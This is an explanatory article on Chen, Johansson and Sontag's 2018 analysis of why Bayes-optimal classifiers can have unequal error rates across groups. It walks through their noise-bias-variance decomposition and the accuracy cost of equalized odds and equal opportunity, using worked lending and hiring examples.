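# Chen, Johansson and Sontag on unfair Bayes-optimal classifiers and the accuracy cost of fairness

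## What do "Bayes-optimal" and "unfair" mean here?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag showed in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) that even the most accurate classifier a set of data allows can make more mistakes on one group of people than on another. Removing that gap with the same data then lowers accuracy, so they advised collecting more examples or measuring new variables before constraining the model.

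A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, usually two. A bank may use one to predict who will repay a loan, and a hospital may use one to identify patients who are likely to die. Machine learning produces these rules from past cases with known outcomes. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study, among other things, whether the rules' mistakes fall evenly on men and women, or on different ethnic groups.

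Chen and colleagues write X for the features, the measured variables that a classifier may use. A is the protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, which divides people into protected groups. Y is the outcome, and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction of it. In one of their experiments, X comes from staff notes about a patient in intensive care, A is the patient's self-reported ethnicity, and Y is whether the patient died in hospital. In the theory, A takes two values, 0 and 1, though the theory extends to more groups.

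In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups and knows only whether each applicant's credit record is good or poor. In each group, 60 applicants have a good record and 60 will repay (Y = 1). The groups differ only in how well the record predicts repayment.

### The best possible classifier

Everything starts from one conditional probability, for which statisticians use the Greek letter η (eta):

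η(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

η is the share of positive outcomes among people in group a whose features are x. In the lender's group 0, η is 0.90 for people with a good record and 0.15 for people with a poor one. In group 1, η is 0.75 for people with a good record and 0.375 for people with a poor one.

If η is known exactly, we can find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on average. For people with features x in group a, predicting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η, and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η. Predicting 1 is therefore better exactly when η is above 1/2, and at 1/2 the two predictions are equally good. The total error is an average of these separate errors, and the prediction for one kind of person doesn't restrict the prediction for any other. Making the better prediction for each kind of person therefore gives the lowest total error that any rule can reach.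 This rule is called the Bayes-optimal classifier.

Rigollet and Weed (2015), in the lecture notes *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, give the same result as an identity. If R(h) is the error of some classifier h and h* is the Bayes-optimal one, then

R(h) − R(h*) = E[ |2η − 1| · 1{h ≠ h*} ]

where E is an average over the population and the last factor is 1 wherever the two classifiers disagree and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is never negative, so no classifier beats h*. It also gives the price of each departure. Overruling the optimal prediction for an applicant with η = 0.90 raises the chance of a mistake from 0.10 to 0.90, a cost of 0.80. For an applicant with η = 0.51 the cost is only 0.02.

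Even h* makes errors. Its error at each point is the smaller of η and 1 − η, so its total error is E[min(η, 1 − η)]. Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and Chen and colleagues call it noise. It cannot exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when the features carry no information about the outcome. In both groups, the lender's optimal rule predicts repayment for a good record and default for a poor one. Its error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12 in group 0 and 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.30 in group 1.

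Chen and colleagues think of this noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so the word is slightly misleading in suggesting pure chance. "Best possible" therefore means best possible given these features. For example, an applicant with a good record who defaults may have had an unstable job, and a lender who knew about the job would have a different η and perhaps a lower Bayes error.

"Bayes-optimal" also means best for someone who knows the true probabilities, which no one does. A real learning algorithm sees a limited sample, so it has to estimate η or approximate the rule another way, and it usually has more error than h*.

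The threshold of 1/2 depends on counting all mistakes equally. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in their textbook chapter *Classification* that it moves when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In their credit-scoring example, lending to someone who fails to pay costs six times what a good loan earns. Lending then breaks even at η = 6/7, or about 0.86, and a lender with those costs would turn away every applicant in group 1, even those with good records. Chen and colleagues count mistakes equally when they define the optimal classifier, so the 1/2 threshold applies to their theorem.

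"Bayes-optimal" could be confused with "Bayes-optimal fair classifier", a phrase common in the technical literature and used, for instance, in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025). The longer phrase refers to the best classifier among those that meet some fairness requirement, while "Bayes-optimal" alone implies no such requirement.

### Measuring the gap

"Unfair", in the 2018 paper, means that a classifier's errors differ between groups. The errors of the lender's optimal rule look like this:

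| Group 0 | Prediction: repays | Prediction: defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Repays (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Defaults (40) | 6 | 34 |

| Group 1 | Prediction: repays | Prediction: defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Repays (60) | 45 | 15 |
| Defaults (40) | 15 | 25 |

There are several ways to turn such tables into a single number per group. The zero-one loss counts 1 for every wrong prediction and 0 for every right one, so its average is simply the error rate. The false positive rate is the share of true negatives (here, defaulters) whom the classifier labels positive. The false negative rate is the share of true positives (repayers) whom it labels negative. Chen and colleagues write γ for whichever measure is in use and define the error gap as

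Γ = |γ₀ − γ₁|

They call it the level of discrimination. For the lender it comes out as follows:

| Measure (γ) | Group 0 | Group 1 | Error gap (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 12/100 = 0.12 | 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.18 |
| False positive rate | 6/40 = 0.15 | 15/40 = 0.375 | 0.225 |
| False negative rate | 6/60 = 0.10 | 15/60 = 0.25 | 0.15 |

The lender's rule is the most accurate one possible with its one feature, but a creditworthy applicant in group 1 is still two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in the other group.

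When the outcome is a number rather than a category, the paper uses the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, averaged within each group. It uses this measure in its experiment on book reviews, where the task is to predict a reader's rating from the text of the review and the groups are books by men and books by women.

Γ is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group is worse off, and that can depend on the error measure. In the paper's census experiment, a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its estimated false negative rate was 0.39 for men and 0.45 for women, though the margins of error overlap. Its false positive rate was 0.11 for men and 0.03 for women. Men had more errors overall, but someone worried about women's salaries being underestimated would look at the false negative rate, which was higher for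 women.

The meaning of "false negative" and "false positive" depends on which outcome the model treats as positive. Here that outcome is repayment, so a false negative is a refusal of someone who would have repaid. Many credit models predict default instead, which makes the same refusal a false positive.

### Three fairness criteria

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two of the standard criteria. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of the group given the true outcome. With two outcomes, this means that false positive rates and false negative rates are equal across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal false negative rates, assuming Y = 1 is the desirable outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong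 to.

Demographic parity is older and ignores the true outcome. It requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. The lender satisfies it by approving 60 of 100 people in each group. Of the 60 approved in group 0, 54 repay. In group 1 only 45 do, and 15 people who would have repaid are refused. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because it allows approval rates to be equal even when people are selected less accurately in one group. They also objected that if the groups repay at different rates, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, and it seems odd to call a predictor discriminatory when it is right about everyone.

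Chen and colleagues measure error-based gaps, not demographic parity. In their terms, equalized odds holds when the gap Γ is zero for both false positives and false negatives, equal opportunity when it is zero for false negatives, and accuracy parity when it is zero for the zero-one loss.

This choice matters because a classifier that makes no errors has no error gap, so better data might improve both accuracy and fairness on error-based measures. When the groups' true rates differ, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues had already noticed the connection between accuracy and error-based fairness, and argued that their criteria would encourage decision makers to collect better features. The gap may not shrink at every step towards perfect prediction, though, since a new feature could help the better-served group more.

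### What the paper assumes

In the paper, "discrimination" means a difference in how well a model predicts for different groups, whether or not anyone intended it. Chen and colleagues assume that any such difference is discriminatory, but they acknowledge that in some domains it may not be, and that decisions there should take this into account. The mathematics does not depend on this assumption, because Γ measures the difference whether or not it is discriminatory. The practical advice depends on it more, since there is little reason to spend money on closing a harmless gap.

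They also take the recorded outcomes as given. Historical bias in the labels is outside the paper's scope, so if the lender's files wrongly list some people in group 1 as defaulters, the error carries into every rate in the tables above.

All criteria of this type also cannot be used to identify what produced a disparity because, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress, error rates depend only on the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and groups. Chen and colleagues divide the gap into parts due to noise, bias and variance, but these are only statistical causes. Their method does not explain why a credit record would be a poorer guide to one group than to another, which is a question about lending and society.

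### The field in 2018

The paper appeared just as research on fair classifiers was taking off. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications on reducing unfairness and counted 46 from 2018, 20 from 2017 and fewer than ten a year before that. Across all years, 212 publications changed how the model learns, 123 altered the training data, and 56 adjusted a model after training, with some doing more than one. One popular way of altering the data, "massaging", changes the recorded outcomes of cases near the decision boundary, which is different from collecting more data.

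Chen and colleagues objected to this work partly because restricting a model, or perturbing the data it learns from, may make its predictions less accurate. They thought that hard to justify where predictions guide medical care or criminal justice. They objected more strongly to methods that randomise, the best known of which is the procedure of Hardt and colleagues. It takes a finished classifier and uses only its prediction and the person's group, which gives four combinations when there are two groups. It sets a probability of a positive prediction for each combination, choosing the four probabilities so that the groups' error rates match at the smallest possible loss. Some people's predictions may then depend on a random draw, which Chen and colleagues considered ethically unjustifiable when scoring how ill a patient is.

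Data collection had received comparatively little study. "Algorithms are only as good as the data they're using," Chen said in *Making ML systems less biased*, an announcement from the authors' laboratory, MIT CSAIL. At the conference, Chen and colleagues said they aimed to find the sources of unfairness to guide resource allocation, a more practical aim than proposing another definition of fairness.

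People building commercial systems had apparently reached a similar view on their own. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. They found that researchers overwhelmingly treated the dataset as fixed, while many interviewees saw the training data as the most important place to intervene. About a fifth of survey respondents worked on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem. The most common remedy, reported by 73% of this group, was collecting more training data. The sample probably leans towards people who already cared about fairness, because Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and, for the interviews, also approached teams whose products had drawn bad press.

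"More training data" usually means more examples, though, and Chen and colleagues also recommended adding new features. For the invented lender, a million more applicants, each with a credit record marked good or poor, would leave the error rates at 0.12 and 0.30, because those rates are calculated as if the lender already knew η exactly. To lower them, the lender would have to learn something else about the applicants.

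## How does the 2018 paper divide unfairness into noise, bias and variance?

A real lender, unlike the invented one, has to learn η from past loans. This adds two causes of error to the missing information. The sample may be misleading by chance, or the type of model may be too simple to fit the pattern in the data. Chen and colleagues split each group's error into parts that match these three causes, so the gap in error between the groups splits the same way.

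They work with averages over all the training sets a learner might have received. If D is a random training set of a fixed size, the expected error of group a is γ̄ₐ = E_D[γₐ(Ŷ_D)], and the expected gap is

Γ̄ = |γ̄₀ − γ̄₁|

The paper averages the signed gap between groups across a learner's models, then takes the absolute value. If half the models favour group 0 and half favour group 1 by equal amounts, the expected gap is therefore zero, even though every model has a gap.

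Theorem 1 is the paper's central result:

γ̄ₐ = N̄ₐ + B̄ₐ + V̄ₐ

Γ̄ = |(N̄₀ − N̄₁) + (B̄₀ − B̄₁) + (V̄₀ − V̄₁)|

N̄ₐ is the group's noise, B̄ₐ its bias and V̄ₐ its variance. The theorem covers the zero-one loss, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the mean squared error. The second line is the first line for group 0 minus the first line for group 1. Its three differences can be positive or negative, so they can offset one another, and removing one cause of unfairness can widen the total gap.

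### The three terms for one person

The division comes from Domingos (2000), *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*. Statisticians already had a standard version for squared loss, but zero-one loss had several competing versions, and Domingos found faults in each. For example, one allowed variance to be negative, and another could assign bias to the Bayes-optimal classifier. He instead defined noise, bias and variance once, for any loss function L, and then examined how they combine.

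The decomposition uses two predictions for each person. The optimal prediction y* has the lowest expected loss given the person's features and group. The main prediction ỹ is the value with the lowest average loss relative to the learner's predictions from all possible training sets. This is the mean under squared loss and the majority vote under zero-one loss, where ỹ is 1 if 60% of training sets lead to a prediction of 1.

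With ŷ_D for the prediction that follows from training set D, the three terms are:

- Noise: N = E_Y[L(y*, Y)], the loss of the optimal prediction relative to the actual outcome.
- Bias: B = L(y*, ỹ), the loss of the main prediction relative to the optimal one.
- Variance: V = E_D[L(ỹ, ŷ_D)], the average loss of the individual predictions relative to the main one.

Under zero-one loss with two classes, a person's bias is 0 if the typical prediction matches the optimal one and 1 if it doesn't. Variance is the share of training sets that produce a model that disagrees with the majority prediction, so it never exceeds 1/2. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) found both extremes of variance when they trained 100 models on different subsamples of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. All 100 models made the same prediction for one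 person, but they were split on another.

Under squared loss the expected error is simply N + B + V. Zero-one loss needs two coefficients:

expected error = c₁N + B + c₂V

Here c₁ = 2p − 1, where p is the share of training sets that lead to the optimal prediction, and c₂ is 1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 if it isn't. Theorem 1 doesn't show these coefficients because its averages already include them. N̄ₐ is the group average of c₁N, and V̄ₐ is the group average of c₂V.

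### The proof

*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, the longer version of the same work, has the clearest proof for zero-one loss. In the case of a single person, the proof has two steps.

Start with one training set. If its model makes the optimal prediction, it is wrong with probability N. If it makes the other prediction, it is right exactly when the optimal prediction is wrong, because there are only two classes, so its error is 1 − N. Averaging over training sets gives

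expected error = pN + (1 − p)(1 − N) = (2p − 1)N + (1 − p)

The next step is to rewrite 1 − p, the share of training sets that lead to a non-optimal prediction. If the main prediction is optimal, then B = 0 and these are the training sets that lead to a different prediction from the main one, so 1 − p = V. If the main prediction is not optimal, then B = 1 and the training sets that lead to a different prediction are the ones that give the optimal one, so p = V and 1 − p = 1 − V. Both cases fit the formula 1 − p = B + c₂V, and substituting it gives the decomposition.

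Chen and colleagues extend the decomposition from one person to a group by averaging over the people in the group. They can average over people and training sets in either order because the draw of the training set doesn't depend on the person whose outcome the model predicts.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag's own addition is to extend the decomposition to false positive and false negative rates. For the false negative rate, they fix the true outcome at 1. The optimal prediction for a given person is then either right or wrong, so the noise term N is 0 or 1, and the same algebra works. The averages must cover only members of the group whose true outcome is 1. The printed theorem applies this condition only to the noise term, but the sum is correct only if bias and variance are averaged over the same people.

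### How variance can reduce error

Take someone with η = 0.8. The optimal prediction is 1, and N = 0.2. Suppose 70% of training sets lead to a prediction of 1. The main prediction is then optimal, so B = 0, V = 0.3 and c₁ = 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The expected error is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.38

If only 40% of training sets lead to a prediction of 1, the main prediction is 0. Now B = 1, V = 0.4, c₁ = −0.2 and c₂ = −1, so the expected error is

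−0.2 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.56

The table adds the two extremes, in which the learner makes the same prediction whatever the training set.

| Training sets predicting 1 | Noise term c₁N | Bias B | Variance term c₂V | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 40% | −0.04 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0% | −0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The bottom two rows have the same bias, but the learner with more variance makes fewer errors. When the typical prediction is wrong, a model that departs from it predicts better. Domingos used this to help explain why unstable methods such as decision trees often classify well even with little data.

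The formula's bias and variance terms also change abruptly at an even split in predictions. If 51% of training sets predict 1, this person's expected error is 0.494, with a bias of 0 and a variance term of +0.49. At 49%, the error barely changes, to 0.506, but the bias is 1 and the variance term is −0.49. Such cases may be common. When Cooper and colleagues trained random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of the people tested had predictions close to an even split. A small change in the learner could therefore move a lot of a group's error from "variance" to "bias". Cooper and colleagues avoid using the main prediction by defining variance as how often two models disagree. This measure changes smoothly but has no matching bias term.

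### Does the noise cancel when comparing models?

Chen and colleagues write that when comparing the gaps of two models, "noise terms cancel, as they are independent of the model". If so, researchers could estimate how the models differ in bias without knowing the noise, which is hard to estimate.

The remark is true for squared loss, where c₁ is always 1, but not generally for zero-one loss, because there c₁ depends on how often the learner finds the optimal prediction. In the table above, N is 0.2 throughout, but the noise term ranges from 0.20 to −0.20.

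The lender shows how this could mislead someone. Its optimal rule has error rates of 0.12 and 0.30, a gap of 0.18. Suppose a second lender learns from small samples and, for every kind of applicant, arrives at the optimal prediction in 90% of them. This learner has no bias, and its variance is 0.1 in both groups. Its coefficient c₁ is 0.8, so the expected errors are

Group 0: 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.1 = 0.196

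Group 1: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 0.340

The gap is now 0.144. The change of 0.036 comes entirely from the coefficient on the noise, since neither lender has any bias and each lender's variance is equal across groups. Someone who assumed that the noise cancelled would wrongly attribute the change to bias.

The paper's appendix contains the reason. In Proposition 2, Chen and colleagues consider homoskedastic noise, meaning noise that is the same for everyone. Under squared loss, this noise contributes nothing to the gap between groups, because the average of a constant is that constant and so each group's error rises by the same amount. They then point out that the noise terms do not cancel for zero-one loss or for false positive and false negative rates, because of the coefficient on the noise term. They are comparing groups there, while the remark in the main text compares models, but the coefficient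 prevents the noise from cancelling in either comparison.

James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, had already identified the underlying problem. For two classes, c₁ = (1 − 2B)(1 − 2V) and c₂ = 1 − 2B. Although the formula is written as a sum, its noise term multiplies noise by factors that depend on bias and variance.

James proposed an alternative that does add up:

expected error = Bayes error + systematic effect + variance effect

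The systematic effect is the extra error from always making the main prediction instead of the optimal one. The variance effect is the further change in error because predictions fluctuate around the main one. For the person with η = 0.8, adding noise, systematic effect and variance effect in that order gives an error of 0.2 + 0 + 0.18 for the 70% learner and 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.24 for the 40% learner. The noise is the same for both, so it cancels between models.

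For the second lender, this version gives a variance effect of 0.076 in group 0 and 0.04 in group 1. The difference is the 0.036 that was hard to explain before. The same amount of fluctuation adds more error in group 0 because its credit records are more informative, so a prediction that departs from the optimal one is more likely to be wrong.

The drawback is that the variance effect depends on the outcomes as well as the learner, so it no longer measures instability alone. Some compromise is unavoidable, because Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that zero-one loss cannot have a "clean" decomposition, although squared loss does. He calls a decomposition clean if the terms add up without coefficients, the noise doesn't depend on the predictions, the variance doesn't depend on the outcomes, and the bias depends only on the central outcome and the central prediction. For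 the 40% learner, dropping the coefficients would give 0.2 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.6, which is impossible because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Most of what Chen and colleagues need still holds. Theorem 1 remains exact for one learner's errors. For the Bayes-optimal classifier, c₁ is 1 and there is no bias or variance, so its gap comes entirely from noise, and their argument about the best possible classifier depends on this. Under squared loss everything holds as written, and Petersen, Holm and colleagues give the decomposition in that form in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023). Only the comparison of classifiers by error rate needs correcting, for example by using the version James proposed.

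### Three scenarios and their remedies

Chen and colleagues illustrate the three terms with three scenarios. In each, they assume that once the features are known, group membership adds no information about the outcome or the model's prediction. In their conference slides, they propose more samples as the remedy for variance, a different class of model for bias and more features for noise.

In the variance scenario, both groups have the same distribution of features. Bias and noise are then equal on average, and Chen and colleagues attribute any perceived discrimination to variance. But under these assumptions the average variance is equal too, so the expected gap is zero. A gap could appear only by chance, in a particular model or a small test sample. A lasting variance gap requires the groups to differ. Chen and colleagues mention unequal sample sizes and features that are more spread out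 in one group, combined with a very flexible model.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, argue that this is the usual situation in image classification. Their models fit the training images almost perfectly, which leaves little bias, so they conclude that the gap on new images is mostly a gap in variance. Forcing errors to be equal on the training images then achieves little, because there are hardly any errors there. They propose adding varied synthetic images for the worst-served group, which is similar to collecting more samples. They also set noise to zero, partly because image datasets usually record a single label per image. But a single label hides any disagreement about what the label should be, so it doesn't show that the image determines the label.

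More samples do not always shrink the gap. As the second lender gathers data, its error rate falls from 0.196 to 0.12 in group 0 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in group 1, so the gap grows from 0.144 to 0.18. More data can also raise a group's error if the model is too rigid to represent the right answer. The 40% learner, for example, would make more errors if extra data only made it more consistent in its wrong prediction.

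In the bias scenario, the chosen model fits one group better even when noise and variance are negligible. A straight line, for example, can fit a short stretch of a curve quite well. If one group's features fall mostly within that stretch and the other's are spread along the whole curve, the line predicts less accurately for the second group. A more flexible model could fit both groups well.

The remedies for bias and variance overlap more than the slides suggest. Petersen and colleagues point out that under-representation can increase a group's bias as well as its variance, because a model that cannot fit both groups will mostly fit the larger one. Collecting more examples from the smaller group may therefore reduce that group's bias without a change of model.

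In the noise scenario, outcomes are harder to predict for people with some features than for others, and one group has more of the hard cases, so even an optimal model has a gap between the groups. Noise is unequal in a different way in the lender example, where the same credit record is less informative for one group. Theorem 1 covers that case too. More samples or another type of model cannot reduce noise, so Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables.

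Chest X-rays are a plausible real case. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study in which a model trained only on women's X-rays still did worse on women than on men for some diseases. They suggest that breast tissue may obscure part of the image. If so, more X-rays of women would not remove the difference, but another kind of measurement might.

The remedies only make sense with these definitions of the terms. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents an auditing tool that also divides group differences into "bias" and "variance", but it examines the errors of a single trained model. It defines bias as the average difference between prediction and outcome, and variance as how widely those differences are spread. On the lender's optimal rule, with enough applicants, this method would find no difference in bias and a large difference in variance, 0.12 against 0.30. In the 2018 paper's terms, that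 rule has no variance and its whole gap is noise, so responding to the audit by collecting more loan records of the same kind would waste money.

### Randomised corrections

Theorem 1 assumes that a trained model always makes the same prediction for the same person, so it doesn't directly cover corrections that use a random draw, such as the procedure of Hardt and colleagues. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the draw as part of the randomness of the training set. Randomising then counts as adding variance to one group's predictions.

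Suppose a lender would approve an applicant with η = 0.8 but reverses that decision at random 10% of the time. Variance rises from 0 to 0.1, and c₁ falls from 1 to 0.8. The expected error rises from 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.26. If the lender reverses enough decisions this way for the group with the lower error, the gap between the groups closes, but predictions for the other group don't improve.

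Proposition 2 covers regression problems where the noise is the same for everyone. Any gap in squared error must then come from bias or variance, so a better model or more data could in principle close it. Chen and colleagues advise against randomising in this case because it would add error unnecessarily. A gap in noise is harder to deal with because, by Proposition 1, closing it without new information requires adding bias or variance. Chen and colleagues observe that most fairness methods do this.

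## Why can the best possible classifier be unfair, and why does further fairness then cost accuracy?

The Bayes-optimal classifier has no bias or variance, so by Theorem 1 any gap in its errors is a gap in noise. It is unfair whenever the features leave more of the outcome unsettled in one group than in the other. Chen and colleagues draw the consequence in Proposition 1:

If N̄₀ ≠ N̄₁, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

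The proof takes one line. Setting Γ̄ = 0 in Theorem 1 and rearranging gives

N̄₁ − N̄₀ = (B̄₀ − B̄₁) + (V̄₀ − V̄₁)

The left side isn't zero, so the right side can't be either. The model must therefore have bias or variance in at least one group, whereas the Bayes-optimal classifier has neither.

A fair model must have bias or variance, but that doesn't mean it must make more mistakes. Under squared loss, bias or variance does raise the error, because error is the sum of noise, bias and variance, and none of these can be negative. Under zero-one loss, extra variance sometimes reduces error, so the claim that fairness lowers accuracy needs a separate argument.

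### Why every fair classifier makes more mistakes

A Bayes-optimal classifier is any classifier with the lowest possible error. If none of them is fair, every fair classifier has a higher error. Put like that, the claim is true almost by definition, and the useful part is the identity from Rigollet and Weed's notes, which gives the size of the difference. In a form that also covers classifiers that randomise, it reads

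R(h) − R(h*) = E[ |2η − 1| · P(h ≠ h*) ]

where P(h ≠ h*) is the probability that h departs from the optimal prediction for a given person. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, state the identity for classifiers learned from random samples, averaging over the samples as well as the people. The argument therefore also covers the expected errors that Chen and colleagues work with.

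Changing the Bayes-optimal decision for a person increases expected error unless η is exactly 1/2, and the increase grows as η moves away from 1/2. Suppose a lender wants to approve more people in one group to reach demographic parity. Each extra approval raises the group's approval rate by the same amount, so the lender adds the fewest expected mistakes by starting with applicants whose η is just below 1/2. Lowering the group's cut-off to 0.4 adds at most 0.2 expected mistakes per extra approval.

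This is why the most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity has a separate cut-off for each group, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, and Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, found. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other and the optimal cut-off is some other number c, Menon and Williamson find that the loss from a departure is proportional to |η − c|. They stress that the trade-off comes from the problem rather than the technique, so a better algorithm cannot avoid it while the data distribution and the fairness requirement stay the same.

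### Ties

The one exception to this argument is when a Bayes-optimal classifier happens to be fair, in which case fairness does not reduce accuracy. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, show that Bayes-optimal classifiers differ from one another only at η = 1/2, where they can assign either label, even at random.

Suppose the lender compares group 0, where the false negative rate was 0.10, with a new group of 100 applicants. In the new group, 50 people have η = 0.9, 20 have η = 0.5 and 30 have η = 0.1, so 58 will repay. The lender expects 18 mistakes in this group whether it approves or refuses the 20 borderline applicants. But the false negative rate is 3/58, or 0.05, if it approves them all, and 13/58, or 0.22, if it refuses them all. Refusing 28% of them at random brings the rate to 0.10, the same as in group 0, so the lender can satisfy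 equal opportunity without losing accuracy. Equalized odds would still reduce accuracy, because it also requires equal false positive rates, and these would be 0.29 in the new group and 0.15 in group 0.

Ties never help to equalise total error, because someone with η = 1/2 adds the same expected error whichever prediction the lender makes. Ties are also rare. Corbett-Davies and colleagues rule them out by assuming that risk varies continuously from person to person, and they note that an arbitrarily small smoothing of the data is enough to satisfy this assumption.

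A tolerance for small gaps probably matters more in practice. If a regulator accepts gaps up to a certain size and the Bayes-optimal classifier is already within that limit, meeting the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy. Menon and Williamson show that this is the case for demographic parity when the features that predict the outcome do little to predict the group.

### Two groups and one test

An employer tests applicants from two equally large groups, here called A and B. Half the applicants in each group can do the job. The test gives only a pass or a fail. It is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, among suited and unsuited applicants alike. With 400 applicants per group, the results are:

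| | Group A: pass | Group A: fail | Group B: pass | Group B: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited (200 per group) | 180 | 20 | 140 | 60 |
| Unsuited (200 per group) | 20 | 180 | 60 | 140 |

In both groups, someone who passes is more likely than not to be suited, so the rule with the fewest mistakes is to hire everyone who passes. Its error is 10% in group A, 30% in group B and 20% overall. The false positive and false negative rates are also 10% in group A and 30% in group B.

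Suppose the employer has to satisfy equalized odds. The procedure of Hardt and colleagues sets two hiring probabilities for each group, one for people who pass the test and one for people who fail it. On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, the reachable points for a group fill a parallelogram. Its corners correspond to hiring nobody, hiring everybody, following the test and doing the opposite.

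Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. Because the test is better for group A, group B's parallelogram lies inside group A's, so the employer can choose any point reachable for group B. Among these points, the employer gets the highest accuracy by following the test in group B.

To bring group A to the same point as group B, the employer has to reverse a quarter of group A's results. It refuses 50 of the 200 people who passed, 45 of whom are suited, and hires 50 of the 200 who failed, 45 of whom are unsuited. The employer then hires 140 suited and 60 unsuited people from group A, the same as from group B. Group B's results don't change, but group A's error rises from 10% to 30% and the overall error from 20% to 30%.

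The identity gives the same figure. Each reversal in group A raises the expected number of errors by |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8. The employer reverses a quarter of that group's results, which adds 0.2 to the group's error rate and 0.1 to the total.

The employer has to pick the 50 at random because it has no information that distinguishes one person who passed from another. This kind of random choice is generally needed when many people share the same features. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, find that if features can fall exactly on the decision boundary, as discrete ones can, the most accurate fair classifiers must be carefully randomised.

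In the terms of Theorem 1, the random reversals give group A a variance term of 0.25 and reduce its noise term from 0.10 to 0.05. The difference between the groups' noise terms therefore grows from 0.20 to 0.25, and the added variance cancels it. Proposition 1 describes this, but the rise in total error comes from the identity.

All of this assumes that the employer knows which group each applicant belongs to. An employer who sees only a pass or a fail must treat everyone with the same result the same way. The two groups' error rates then match only if people who fail are as likely to be hired as people who pass, which means ignoring the test and being wrong half the time. Equalized odds then lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points instead of 10.

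With richer features, the employer could do better than that. Menon and Williamson show that when group membership is not an input, the best rule shifts each person's cut-off according to how strongly their other features indicate the group. Whether group membership is an input matters for reading the 2018 paper, because Chen and colleagues let the classifier use the protected attribute in their theory but leave it out in their experiments.

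### It depends which errors have to be equal

Under equalized odds, group B gained nothing. The same is true of any rule that equalises total error. Group B's 30% is already the lowest error that the test allows, so the employer can only close the gap by making more mistakes about group A. If both groups are to have the same error rate, it must be at least 30%. More generally, with fixed features, the price of equal error rates is

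(population share of the better-served group) × (difference in Bayes error)

which is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 here. If group A made up 90% of the applicants, the price would be 0.18.

A false negative rate has no such floor, because the employer could bring it to zero in both groups by hiring everyone. The employer can therefore lower group B's false negative rate with the same test, but only by accepting more false positives. If the employer hires everyone in group B who passes and two-thirds of those who fail, the group's false negative rate falls from 0.30 to 0.10, matching group A's, while its false positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.77.

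There is also a cheaper way to equalise false negative rates, which is to refuse two-ninths of the people in group A who passed:

| Rule | Group A: false negatives | Group A: false positives | Group B: false negatives | Group B: false positives | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equal opportunity, hiring more of group B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
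| Equal opportunity, hiring fewer of group A | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The last row is the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity with this test. An employer who used an optimiser to find such a rule would get this one, and would hire no additional suited applicants from group B. (A later section discusses whether this kind of equality is worth having.) If the test gave a detailed score instead of a pass or fail, the employer could move a cut-off and add the people nearest to it first, so hiring more of group B would usually reduce accuracy less.

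For false negatives, Chen and colleagues' noise term is the false negative rate of the rule that minimises total error, not the lowest achievable rate. Whether noise differs between groups also depends on the error measure. If the best rule makes 10 false negatives and 20 false positives in one group of 100, and 20 false negatives and 10 false positives in another group of 100, total noise is equal and Proposition 1 has no bearing on the gap in total error. But if the groups have equal base rates, the second group's false negative rate is twice the first's.

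### When the argument applies

Chen and colleagues write that giving up accuracy for fairness makes sense only if the model is close to Bayes-optimal and nobody can measure further predictive variables. The recorded outcomes must also be correct, since mistakes in them would distort both the lowest achievable error and the accuracy lost to fairness.

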